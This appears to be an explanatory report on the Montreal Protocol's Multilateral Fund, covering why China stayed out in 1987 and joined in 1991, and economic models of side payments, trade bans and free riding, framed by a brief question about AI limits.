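# Payments to China under the Montreal Protocol, and whether payments could bring China into limits on AI

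## The ozone treaty, its gases and its fund

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation. Every country now belongs to it. Developing countries were given later deadlines than developed countries and, since 1991, have received money from a fund that developed countries pay into. China stayed out in 1987 but joined in 1991, and later became the largest producer of the controlled chemicals and the fund's largest recipient.

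In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty, reported that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old gases stay in the air for decades. Under current policies, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from WMO, the UN's weather agency.

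### From CFCs to HFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) dates their invention to 1928, when industry wanted a substitute for the hazardous gases then in household refrigerators. By the middle of the century manufacturers were also using them in air conditioners, plastics and aerosol cans. CFCs do not burn and hardly react with anything, which made them safe to have in a kitchen and is also the source of the trouble. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up intact to the stratosphere, a journey of two to five years according to Infoplease's *Ozone FAQ*. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, and a cycle begins:

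Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom out of an ozone molecule, then passes it to a loose oxygen atom. This cycle doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules, according to Infoplease. With less ozone, more ultraviolet-B reaches the ground, where it causes cataracts and skin cancers and weakens immune responses.

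Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were the stopgap. They also contain hydrogen, which lets reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere break down most of an HCFC release before it can reach the stratosphere. Some of the chlorine still gets there, and the parties (the countries bound by the treaty) eventually set an end date for HCFCs too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) have no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap heat. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* lists HFCs with 53 to 14,800 times the warming effect of the same weight of carbon dioxide. The most potent of them, HFC-23, is a by-product of making HCFC-22. In 2016 the parties agreed the Kigali Amendment, which phases HFCs down but does not eliminate them. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

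Because the treaty added gases in stages, a factory in a developing country could take a grant to move from CFCs to HCFCs and find some years later that the treaty covered HCFCs too.

The parties measure the gases in ODP tonnes (ODP stands for ozone-depleting potential) because equal weights of different gases destroy very different amounts of ozone. A chemical's ODP tonnes are its weight in tonnes multiplied by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. One tonne of CFC-11 is therefore one ODP tonne, while one tonne of HCFC-22 is 0.055. The *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, puts developing countries' latest yearly HCFC consumption at 218,555 metric tonnes, or 12,857 ODP tonnes. This difference matters when comparing what the fund paid per ODP tonne for CFCs and for HCFCs, because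 an HCFC project removes about seventeen tonnes of gas for each ODP tonne.

### Deadlines, and later deadlines

For each family of gases, the treaty sets a baseline, usually a country's average over specified years, and a series of cuts from it. The cuts apply to production and to consumption. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so nobody has to count the equipment that uses the gases. Governments report their own figures every year, and a committee of ten parties examines cases in which a country has missed a target. According to the Stimson Center, the committee relies mostly on publicity and offers of help.

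Article 5 of the treaty let developing countries delay the early controls by ten years. The current text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, covers a developing country if its yearly consumption of CFCs and halons (related gases for fighting fires) was below 0.3 kilograms per head when it joined or at any time after that until 1999. To use the delay, the country had to stay under the same limit. This is a minor concession for a small country, but China had about 1.13 billion people in 1990, so the limit would have allowed it some 340,000 ODP tonnes a year. By comparison, the Multilateral Fund counts 510,094 ODP tonnes of production and consumption phased out with its help in all developing countries since 1991.

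The rule contains no income test, and China has kept its developing-country status as it has grown richer. Before the US Senate ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022, it voted 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country. Cooling Post's *World News* links the vote to complaints that later deadlines give Chinese firms an unfair advantage in the HFC market.

Article 5 also ties the poorer countries' duties to the richer countries' money. Its fifth paragraph says that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology, meaning the supply of equipment, licences or know-how on terms the recipient can accept. If a government has taken all practicable steps but still cannot meet a limit because the money or technology has not come, it may notify the Secretariat. Nobody may then start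 non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met and decided what to do. This gives recipients a lawful way to press donors to meet their obligations, but no right to abandon the limits on their own, since the parties decide together what happens next.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 penalizes countries that stay out of the treaty by restricting their trade in the controlled chemicals. The 1987 version, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required every party to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force, or by the start of 1990. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties, but developed countries still could. Under the accounting rule that the *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1989), East Germany's law gazette, printed with the treaty, a party could no longer subtract such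 exports from its own consumption after 1 January 1993, so each tonne sold to a non-party used up a tonne of the seller's own allowance.

The present text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, is stricter. It bans exports to non-parties by every party, and its reach goes beyond the chemicals themselves:

- Parties had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs or halons and then ban imports of those products from non-parties, except where a party had objected to the list. For a country hoping to sell refrigerators abroad, this may matter more than the ban on the gas.
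- For goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent, parties had only to study whether a ban was feasible.
- Parties must discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making and using the chemicals, and must not give new subsidies, credits or guarantees for exports of plant that would help a non-party produce them. Equipment for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals is exempt.

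The trade penalty is for unrestrained production, so a country that has not joined the treaty can still trade freely if the parties find that it keeps to the limits and it submits data to prove it. A country also counts as a non-party for any gas whose controls it has not accepted. China joined in 1991, but it had to accept later amendments as well to avoid the later bans on trade in HCFCs and HFCs. The HFC trade ban does not begin until 2033.

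### The Multilateral Fund

*The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Ozone Secretariat, 1987) included the trade ban but no fund, and its Article 10 was headed "Technical assistance". The parties created the Multilateral Fund at their London meeting in 1990, and it began work in 1991. In London they also added a statement to the treaty's preamble, reproduced by the Ozone Secretariat, that the sum required was "predictable", so donors could expect their payments to end.

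The fund pays for incremental cost, which is the extra amount a firm spends to switch away from a controlled chemical, beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a factory was about to spend $1 million on a new refrigerator line and a CFC-free line costs $1.3 million, the incremental cost is $300,000. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*, the official list of such costs, covers plant conversion, patents and royalties, staff retraining, research to adapt a technology to local conditions, and the early closure of factories. Under the annex, assessors should also take account of any savings from the new technology and choose the cheapest effective option. Higher running costs qualify only for a transition period.

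Under the present Article 10, the fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs". Firms know their own costs better than any committee does and have reason to overstate them, while donors have reason to understate them. The parties left these disputes to an Executive Committee, which they elect each year, with seven members from developed countries and seven from Article 5 countries. The committee sets the criteria for projects and approves them. If it can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group. The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* explains that this prevents either donors or recipients from dominating. According to the Multilateral Fund, China held one of the Article 5 seats in 2025, and the United States held one of the developed-country seats.

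Developed countries' contributions follow the United Nations scale of assessments, which divides the UN's own budget largely by national income. No country pays more than 22 per cent of the total, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). A donor may spend up to a fifth of its contribution directly on approved projects in a country of its choice. Four agencies carry out the rest of the work: the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the UN Environment Programme. The recipient government must consent to every payment. The fund's terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IX*, bar it from promising money that donors have not yet paid in.

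The parties settle the budget every three years. It began at $240 million for 1991–1993 and reached $965 million for 2024–2026. By 2025 the committee had approved a total of $4.49 billion for 144 countries. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The other $335 million is carry-over, about a third of the previous budget, which suggests that the fund had been spending more slowly than planned. The package is well short of the $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion estimated by the treaty's own expert panel, which allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks. The Ozone Secretariat nonetheless calls the package adequate.

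Economists would class these grants as side payments, meaning money or other benefits given to a country so that joining an agreement leaves it better off than staying out. If a limit costs a country $10 million and the extra ozone its own cuts protect is worth $6 million to it, any payment above $4 million makes joining worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the ozone that other countries protect, because the country benefits from that whether or not it joins. If the fund covered the whole $10 million, the country would be $6 million better off, so paying full incremental cost is more generous than is needed to persuade a country to join, at least where the agreed costs are close to the real ones.

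This country could also have reason to join without being paid. If staying out would cost it $5 million in lost trade, it does better to join and bear a net loss of $4 million. Either the trade restrictions in Article 4 or the payments under Article 10 can therefore lead a country to join. The treaty contained both by the time China joined, so the date it joined cannot show which of them led it to do so.

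### China's dates

Most of China's obligations follow the general timetable for Article 5 countries.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | China joins the treaty, including the London changes that created the fund |
| July 1999 | CFC limit begins, at the average level of 1995–1997 |
| January 2010 | Deadline for ending CFCs; China reports its phase-out complete, apart from small exempted medical uses |
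| September 2021 | Kigali Amendment on HFCs enters into force for China |
| January 2025 | HCFC limit falls to 32.5 per cent of the 2009–2010 average |
| January 2030 | HCFCs due to end, apart from an allowance averaging 2.5 per cent of the baseline a year until 2040, mainly for servicing existing equipment |

Did the payments bring China into the treaty and keep it compliant, or would the trade ban and China's own interests have been enough? And would a similar bargain, with money or technology in return for restraint, work for internationally agreed limits on building or training the most capable AI systems?

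## Negotiating history: why China stayed out in 1987 and joined in 1991

When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, China's ministries were divided over whether to join. Zhao and Ortolano give the fullest account of the dispute in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003). Jimin Zhao interviewed officials from the main agencies involved, mostly in 1997.

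### The dispute in Beijing

Scientists raised the subject first. Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began studying ozone depletion and China's possible part in it in 1984. Song Jian, who ran the state science commission, learned of the work and in May 1986 sent observers to Rome for a United Nations working group on the ozone layer.

The economic ministries divided largely according to what their factories made. The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried that China would have to import substitutes for CFCs and that plants making the old chemicals would close. Most of those plants were new. China had twelve CFC factories by 1989 and India had four, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010). The State Planning Commission also opposed joining because it thought China had neither the money nor the technology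 to replace the chemicals, and it feared slower growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised the makers of household refrigerators, wanted to join. It argued that the treaty's members would refuse to import Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs as long as China stayed out.

In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, told the National Environmental Protection Agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits. The ministries taking part were preoccupied with trade, according to Zhao and Ortolano. Even so, they agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid.

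This was a curious reason to refuse the 1987 text, which required little of China for a decade. But cuts would come eventually, and in 1987 nobody knew what they would cost. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) points out that DuPont, a major American CFC producer, had stopped looking for substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986. Many of the substitutes later sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced.

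Staying out also gave China something to bargain with. It already consumed more of the chemicals than any other developing country, and the columnist Donella Meadows reported a plan to supply 200 million Chinese households with refrigerators. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double the world's 1986 CFC production even if all four kept to the treaty's limits. A spokesman for China's environmental agency said in an interview that ozone loss would hurt the Chinese more than anyone, since they were a fifth of humanity, but that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals.

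### What China and India asked for

China made its condition public in March 1989, at a conference on the ozone layer in London. Its environment commissioner proposed an international fund, paid for entirely by industrialized countries, and asked them to give the Third World the more expensive substitutes "free of charge". Later that spring, at the first meeting of the treaty's members, in Helsinki, the Chinese delegates attended as non-members and submitted a paper entitled "Establish an international fund for protecting the ozone layer".

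India lobbied alongside China. Both governments argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should bear most of the cost, and that poor countries had to spend their limited resources on fighting poverty and disease. Consumption figures supported the claim about damage, since in 1987 developed countries used about twenty times as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as developing countries did.

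Their priorities differed, though. India was especially worried about depending on foreign suppliers for chemicals it could not make itself, above all the transitional substitutes, which the treaty's members expected to ban some decades later. It wanted outright transfer of the technology. Many of the manufacturers that owned it were unwilling to hand it over, and their governments said they could not force the companies to do so.

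### Why the United States resisted, and why it gave way

The administration of President George H. W. Bush had repeatedly endorsed helping developing countries switch away from CFCs. But on 9 May 1990, at a preparatory meeting in Geneva, it announced that it opposed the fund. It held that any aid should come from the World Bank's existing resources. The Christian Science Monitor's *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking* attacked the reversal the following month.

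The cost can hardly have been the main objection. The United States had begun taxing CFCs that January and expected the tax to raise $400 million in its first year, according to William Reilly, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in his *Opening Statement at the Second Meeting of Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The American share of the fund turned out to be $13.3 million a year, about 3 per cent of the expected tax revenue.

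The White House worried about the precedent. Governments were preparing to negotiate a climate treaty, and if rich countries accepted that they must pay poor ones to give up CFCs, they could face a far larger bill for coal and oil. When the White House announced its change of mind on 15 June, it worded the statement to avoid setting that precedent. Sununu (1990), in *Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu*, backed a fund "in a nonprecedential framework" and set three tests for any such scheme: adequate scientific evidence of the cause, strong evidence that the planned steps would work, and a cost that was "reasonable and predictable". Reilly repeated the tests in London two weeks later and added that other issues might not pass them.

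An unnamed administration source gave the Associated Press one explanation for the change in the US position over those five weeks (Roanoke Times, 1990). US officials had recognized that refusing to help would alienate China and India and keep them from signing. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), had warned that same week that American opposition could unravel the whole treaty.

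White House aides described other pressures in a news report from the time, reprinted in Washington Monthly's *Beating Around the Bush, Part II* (2015). Chemical company executives had urged Bush to support the fund because it would give countries such as India the money to buy new American products. Secretary of State James Baker had warned that Chief of Staff John Sununu's resistance was damaging relations with European allies. The aides said that neither pressure existed on global warming, where Bush's advisers also doubted the science and the administration did not change its position.

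These accounts are compatible, and all come from insiders with reputations to protect. If the aides were right, China and India's threat to stay out worked partly because American industry stood to gain from the payments.

### The London bargain

The members met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990, and 42 non-member countries, including China and India, also attended. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records the settlement.

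Developing countries won the principle they had asked for, that the fund would meet all agreed incremental costs with money "additional to other financial transfers". This ruled out the American idea of reusing World Bank resources. Developing countries also got half the seats on the Executive Committee. The United States had been expected to push for giving the largest contributors the most say, and Reilly had asked for a permanent American seat. The terms of reference gave no country a permanent seat, but the developed countries chose the United States for the first committee.

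The United States got its other conditions. The World Bank would run the investment programme under the committee's authority, and UNEP's *Decision II/8*, the legal text that set up the fund, states that the arrangement is "without prejudice" to any future arrangements on other environmental issues.

China and India got much less on technology transfer than they had demanded. The new text requires each member to take "every practicable step" to ensure that technology is transferred, and transferred "under fair and most favourable conditions". This is weaker than Pfluger's account, which says the text required developed countries to transfer the best available substitutes. The text does not force companies to sell licences, let alone give them away. One developing-country delegate complained that rich countries could pass laws to stop exports of ozone-destroying technology, yet said they could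 not guarantee exports of harmless technology.

At the close, India's representative said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, that the new text met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. China's representative said that useful progress had been made and that he would recommend ratification.

### How much of the first budget depended on China

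*Time* magazine, in *Letting the Earth Breathe Easier*, reported a fund of $240 million over three years, but the members had agreed on $160 million, which they could raise by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties". The terms did not name the countries, but few people in the room can have doubted which were meant, since Tolba had just told them that two of the nations still outside held over a third of the world's people. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, similarly offered at least $9 million from Britain, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The lower figure is almost exactly Britain's share of $160 million.

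China deposited its accession with the United Nations on 14 June 1991, five days before the members' next meeting, in Nairobi. The members then added $20 million to the fund's budget for each of 1992 and 1993 because China had joined, bringing the total to $200 million. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) records that Tolba told the meeting that ratification by China would mean adjusting the fund to $200 million.

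| Part of the 1991–1993 budget | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| $160 million | Nothing further; agreed in June 1990 |
| $40 million | China's accession; added in June 1991 |
| $40 million | Further accessions, in practice India's |

As reported, part of the fund's first capital, a third, depended on China and India joining. India's role is an inference, because the agreements of 1990 and 1991 do not name it. India was still outside the Protocol when the total reached $200 million, it was the only other country of China's size, and it joined in June 1992.

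The $40 million added for China increased the whole fund, with no promise that China would receive that amount. By the Nairobi meeting, donors had paid only $12.7 million, less than a quarter of what they had pledged for 1991. The fund was also officially interim, because the London changes to the treaty needed twenty ratifications and had only two. China therefore accepted the amended treaty before most of the countries that were supposed to pay into the fund.

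### Four explanations

The best evidence that money mattered is the ministries' internal agreement not to sign without aid. The public demands of 1989 are weak evidence, because a government that wants money will naturally tell donors that it can't join without it. The sequence of events also fits, since China set a condition, the members largely met it, and China joined within a year. Zhao and Ortolano call the fund "a driving force" in ratification.

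But their evidence has a weakness. Zhao's interviews took place about six years after the event, and many were with officials of the environmental agency. By then the agency had gained staff, training, foreign travel and influence over other ministries from administering the fund's money, so its officials had good reason to remember the fund as decisive. Later writers add little independent support. Pfluger's account of China draws heavily on Zhao's work, and the Stimson Center, which says the fund attracted China, cites Pfluger.

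Developing countries did not generally require money to join. More than twenty, including Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Malaysia, were already members when the London meeting created the fund, though some may have expected aid to follow. None of them could have undermined the treaty by staying out as China could, so none could have demanded as much money to join.

One explanation is that China feared losing export markets. Trade dominated the ministries' study, and the light industry ministry based its case for joining on refrigerator exports. The treaty had included a trade ban since 1987, but the ban did China little harm in the nearly four years before it joined. Members could not buy CFCs from outsiders, but China was a net importer and had few to sell. The measures that would have hurt it had not yet taken effect. Members adopted the list of banned products, which included refrigerators,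 at Nairobi in the same month that China joined, and import bans were due to follow by about 1993.

Staying out would also have threatened China's supply of CFCs. Imports made up 40 per cent of its CFC consumption in 1991. Treaty members accounted for more than 90 per cent of world production and consumption, and from 1993 they could not sell CFCs to non-members. Outside the treaty, China would have had to build more CFC plants quickly or go without, just as its refrigerator industry was expanding.

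The trade ban is only a partial explanation. It covered products containing the chemicals, so a Chinese firm could in principle have converted only its export line and kept using CFCs in goods sold at home. Foam makers sold mostly within China and had few foreign sales to lose. Pfluger argues that the fund was the only real incentive for such firms to change.

*Access to substitutes.* China wanted to keep up with foreign technology, and its planning commission had objected that the country could not replace the chemicals on its own. Access was a more practical concern by 1990 than in 1987, because DuPont, AT&T and others had begun to announce substitutes for some uses. China had asked for free supply, but it joined after getting only a promise of practicable steps. Either the guarantee mattered less than the negotiators had said, or they expected to use the fund's money to buy what the treaty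 did not secure. The second reading is plausible because the fund could pay for patents and royalties. Under that reading, technology is hard to separate from money as a motive.

A later dispute over methyl bromide, a pesticide, shows that substitutes could matter more than aid. The members added it to the treaty in 1992. China could get further money for demonstration projects on alternatives only by ratifying that change, but it still had not done so when Zhao and Ortolano published more than a decade later. The agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly objected that nobody had shown the alternatives would work in Chinese conditions.

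*Diplomatic standing.* In June 1989 Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing, and Western governments responded with sanctions. At most, this made China readier to accept what was offered in London. Joining a popular environmental treaty would have been an easy way to appear cooperative again, and many delegations did congratulate China in Nairobi. But the crackdown cannot explain China's terms, because the demand for a fund dates from March 1989. Neither China's closing statement in London nor its announcement in Nairobi mentions the crackdown. The officials Zhao interviewed did speak of China's image, but mainly as a responsible country and a leading voice among developing ones. A government concerned mainly with its image would also have had good reason to join sooner and bargain less.

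### India's extra year

India faced the same trade ban and could draw on the same fund, and its delegate left London sounding at least as satisfied as China's. It joined a year later. (Pfluger has both countries signing in June 1990, a day apart, but the official reports list both as outsiders at London and India as one still in June 1991.)

Pfluger's explanation is that the offer was worth less to India. Two-thirds of India's users of the chemicals were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find, and many thought the phase-out would ruin them. India only began to open its economy in the late 1980s, about a decade after China, so its government saw less immediate opportunity in the fund. Its environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular, while China's environmental agency saw it as a chance to grow. Accepting Western money was also politically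 awkward in India, where a vocal minority objected to what it called green imperialism.

The comparison with India makes it unlikely that the offer of money alone determined when a country joined. It does not show what did, because India and China differed in their exports, industry, bureaucracy and public debate.

The same difficulty affects all the testimony about China. China accepted the money, the promise on technology and the trade ban together, so nobody saw how it would have responded to the trade ban without a fund. Knowing that would settle the argument. If the United States had held out against a fund in June 1990, China would have had until about 1993 to decide whether its condition for joining was real or a bargaining position. It never had to make that decision, so interviews can't establish what it would have decided, and statistical tests across many countries can only approximate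 the answer.

The documents support a more limited conclusion. The ministries could agree to join on the condition that China received aid, which addressed the planning commission's complaint that China couldn't afford to change. The trade ban gave the refrigerator industry's ministry a reason to want that condition met and the government a reason not to wait much beyond 1991.

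## Models and ratification statistics: what payments and trade bans can do

Economists offer two kinds of indirect evidence on what China would have done with only the fund or only the trade ban. Some have modeled how a government decides whether to join a treaty, which shows what payments and trade bans could do in principle. Others have searched the ratification records of many countries for signs of what influenced governments in practice.

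### Why countries free ride

A country that gives up CFCs bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. It can avoid that cost by continuing to use CFCs and still be protected by other countries' cuts, which economists call free riding. A government can stop free riding within its own country with taxes and fines, but no authority can do the same to governments, which may refuse to join a treaty and can usually leave one after giving notice. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 2000) concludes that environmental treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by staying in than by leaving, once it has allowed for how the others would react.

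Barrett (1994) found that when many countries share a resource, self-enforcing agreements can achieve little more than the countries would separately. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) covers the same problem for students. A standard textbook example shows why it arises. Suppose each unit of gas any country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs the country that does it q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because the next would cost it more than it gains. Members of a coalition of k countries count one another's benefits as well as their own, so each cuts k units.

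With three members, each cuts 3 units at a cost of 4.5. A member that leaves goes back to cutting 1 unit at a cost of 0.5, which saves it 4. But the two remaining members now cut only 2 units each, so the three countries' total falls from 9 to 5, and the leaver loses 4 in benefits. It gains nothing by leaving, and the coalition holds. With four members, a leaver saves 7.5 and loses only 6, so it goes. In general, the gain from leaving a coalition of k countries is

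(k − 1)(k − 3) / 2

and the largest coalition that holds together has three members, however many countries there are in the world. The number three comes from the particular costs and benefits assumed here. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, used a different version of the game and found that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others.

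By the same formula, a trade loss of 1.5 would be a large enough penalty to keep the fourth member in the treaty, but a coalition of ten would require a loss of 31.5 and a coalition of twenty a loss of 161.5. Bigger coalitions do more good but are harder to hold together, which fits Barrett's more general finding that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when countries have the most to gain from it.

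Payments don't help much in this example. The countries are identical, so each would rather receive money than pay it, and the donors would have to be members that are also tempted to leave. Barrett writes that payments by themselves have "virtually no effect" on what a treaty can achieve when it depends on threats that countries would really carry out.

Ozone was different because the countries were so unequal. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States had so much to lose from skin cancer, and could replace CFCs so cheaply, that cutting them was worthwhile even if no other country did. A country in that position has no reason to leave the cuts to others, and it may gain by paying a poorer country to cut too.

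### The participation condition

The example of side payments given earlier, with its costs in millions of dollars, can now take a general form. A country joins if

b + s + t ≥ c

where b is the benefit it gets from its own cuts, s is the payment it receives for joining, t is the trade loss it avoids by joining, and c is what the cuts cost it. As in that example, the benefit of other countries' cuts doesn't count. Donors have a condition of their own. They will pay only if s is less than what they gain from the country's cuts.

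Take a country with b = 10 and c = 30. Without a trade ban, donors have to pay at least 20. If staying out would cost the country 15 in lost trade, a payment of 5 is enough.

| Payment (s) | Trade loss avoided (t) | b + s + t | Does it join at a cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | No |
| 20 | 0 | 30 | Yes, just |
| 0 | 15 | 25 | No |
| 5 | 15 | 30 | Yes, just |
| 0 | 20 | 30 | Yes, just |
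| 30 | 0 | 40 | Yes |

The trade ban can determine whether there is a deal. The country will join for a payment of 20 without the ban, or 5 with it. If donors gain 50 from the country's cuts, they will pay either amount, so the ban only saves them money. If they gain 12, they will pay 5 but not 20, so the country joins only if the ban is in place.

The last row is closest to the treaty's rule, under which the fund pays all of the agreed incremental cost. With s equal to c, any country that gets some benefit from its own cuts should join without being threatened. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, argues that the ban still has a purpose, because the payments make sure developing countries are no worse off inside the treaty, while the trade threat makes them worse off outside it. The threat matters most to a government that puts b near zero, or that expects the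 committee to agree to less than its real costs. Barrett also argues that the payments made the threat fair, because without them the members would have been punishing poor countries for refusing to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused.

Between 1987 and 1991, s and t both rose, and c probably fell. Under the condition, each change made joining more attractive to China. Because they came in the same few years, the dates are weak evidence of which change led China to join.

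The condition also treats China as a single decision-maker, although its planning commission was looking at c and its light industry ministry at t. A payment that exactly offsets the country's net cost may still fail if the ministry that bears the cost receives none of the money, so a country's agreement can cost more than the formula implies.

### Holding out for more

When donors gain more from a country's joining than the country needs to be paid, the two sides can bargain over the difference. In the example, any payment between 20 and 50 leaves both better off, and an even split of the gain gives a payment of 35. If a trade ban would cost the country 15 for staying out, the range becomes 5 to 50 and the even split gives 27.5. The ban therefore saves the donors 7.5 even if the country would have joined without it, provided that enforcing it costs them nothing.

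China and India may have been able to get more than they did. In *Who will win the ozone game* (1993), a game-theory study from the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, Heister argues that developing countries did not exploit their strong bargaining position over payments. One sign of this is the incremental-cost rule, which repays a country's expenses (30 in the example) but gives it no share of what donors gain from an intact ozone layer. Heister also argues that the ten-year delay for developing countries made the agreement unstable. For example, a country could join, avoid the trade ban for a decade at little cost, and reopen the bargain when its own cuts fall due.

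A government that expects payment has reason to look reluctant. Suppose b is 35 and c is 30, so the country would join without payment. If it sees others receiving 20, it may wait. The London settlement gave most countries little reason to wait, because the fund was open to every eligible member, including those that had joined before it existed. Holding out made sense only for a country whose absence could make the treaty fail, and even China had little more to gain by waiting once the principle of paying agreed costs was established.

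A country can also improve its position by producing more before it bargains. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) looks for evidence of this in CFC output, arguing that governments expecting a treaty have an incentive to change production before talks begin. China's new CFC plants fit this theory, but they could equally be explained by its demand for refrigerators and its shortage of CFCs. The treaty later created a similar incentive by setting China's first CFC limit at its average level for 1995–1997, so every extra tonne in those years raised the limit.

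Donors also have trouble finding out c. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (1995) treats the Multilateral Fund as a case of adverse selection, the problem an insurer faces when customers know their own health and it does not. A country whose real cost is 20 can say that its cost is 30 and collect 20 instead of the 10 it needs. If donors refuse to pay more than 10, they save money on the countries that exaggerate but lose those whose cost really is 30. Audits and standard cost lists reduce the problem but can't remove it.

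### Promises to pay and threats to stop trade

Payments solve free riding among polluters but create it among donors. Suppose ten donors each owe 2 towards a payment of 20, and each gains 5 from the recipient's cuts. If one donor keeps its 2 and the cuts shrink by a tenth, it saves 2 and loses 0.5. Every donor has the same incentive to withhold payment. This is why Barrett (2000) says that the side payments "ratcheted up" the problem in the ozone treaty. The difficulty was now in getting rich countries to pay for other countries' cuts, rather than to cut their own emissions. The trade ban does not help, because it applies to countries that have not accepted the limits, and a donor that pays late is still a member.

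A country considering whether to join will discount a promise it doesn't trust. If it expects to receive half of a promised 20, its total is 10 + 10, short of the 30 needed for it to join. Avoiding a trade loss of 15 raises the total to 35, so the trade ban makes up for its doubts about the donors and it joins. China joined when donors had paid in less than a quarter of their pledges for 1991, so either it trusted them to pay later or it had reasons to join besides the money. Article 5 also gave it some protection if they did not pay.

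Donors have the opposite worry, that a government will take the money and keep its factories running. Paying in instalments, and checking the results of each before paying the next, limits how much either side can lose at once.

Trade threats also have a credibility problem, because a country that stops trading with an outsider loses the trade too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that punishments usually become less believable as they become more severe. The prospect of a harsh penalty may also lead members to weaken the limits it is meant to enforce.

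In Barrett's view, leakage made the ozone treaty's threat of a trade ban believable. When members cut production, factories outside the treaty can expand to supply the same customers, and members lose business without protecting much ozone. A trade ban stops this, so members had a commercial reason to carry out the threat, which is rare among sanctions.

Even so, a ban by only a few countries is too weak to make others join. Suppose the trade loss from staying out, t, is 30 multiplied by the treaty members' share of the world market. A country that needs t to reach 20 will join only when members make up two-thirds of the market. If every country waits for the others, the treaty fails, even though all of them would have been willing to join together. Once the share passes two-thirds, each new member gives the rest more reason to join. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental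 agreements* (Barrett 1997) shows that the threat of a ban may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which keeps it from taking effect until enough countries have ratified. The Montreal Protocol's clause required ratification by at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption.

Payments and bans can reinforce each other. In the same example, a payment of 10 lowers the share at which the country joins from two-thirds to one-third. Once payments bring in the early members, the ban can cost outsiders enough that others join for smaller payments or none. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modeled climate agreements between two groups of countries. For some parameter values, the threat of an embargo on outsiders would hold a global agreement together if it were credible, but members would not carry it out. Payments among the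 members made the threat credible in some of these cases. For other values, the embargo was unnecessary, had no effect or made matters worse, so a treaty with a trade ban will not always do better.

In 1991 the threat of a trade ban was believable to China, since most of the world market was already inside the treaty. China might have had grounds for a legal complaint, because the ban probably breaks world trade rules against discrimination, according to Barrett (2000). But China did not join the World Trade Organization until 2001, so it could not have brought a case there before then.

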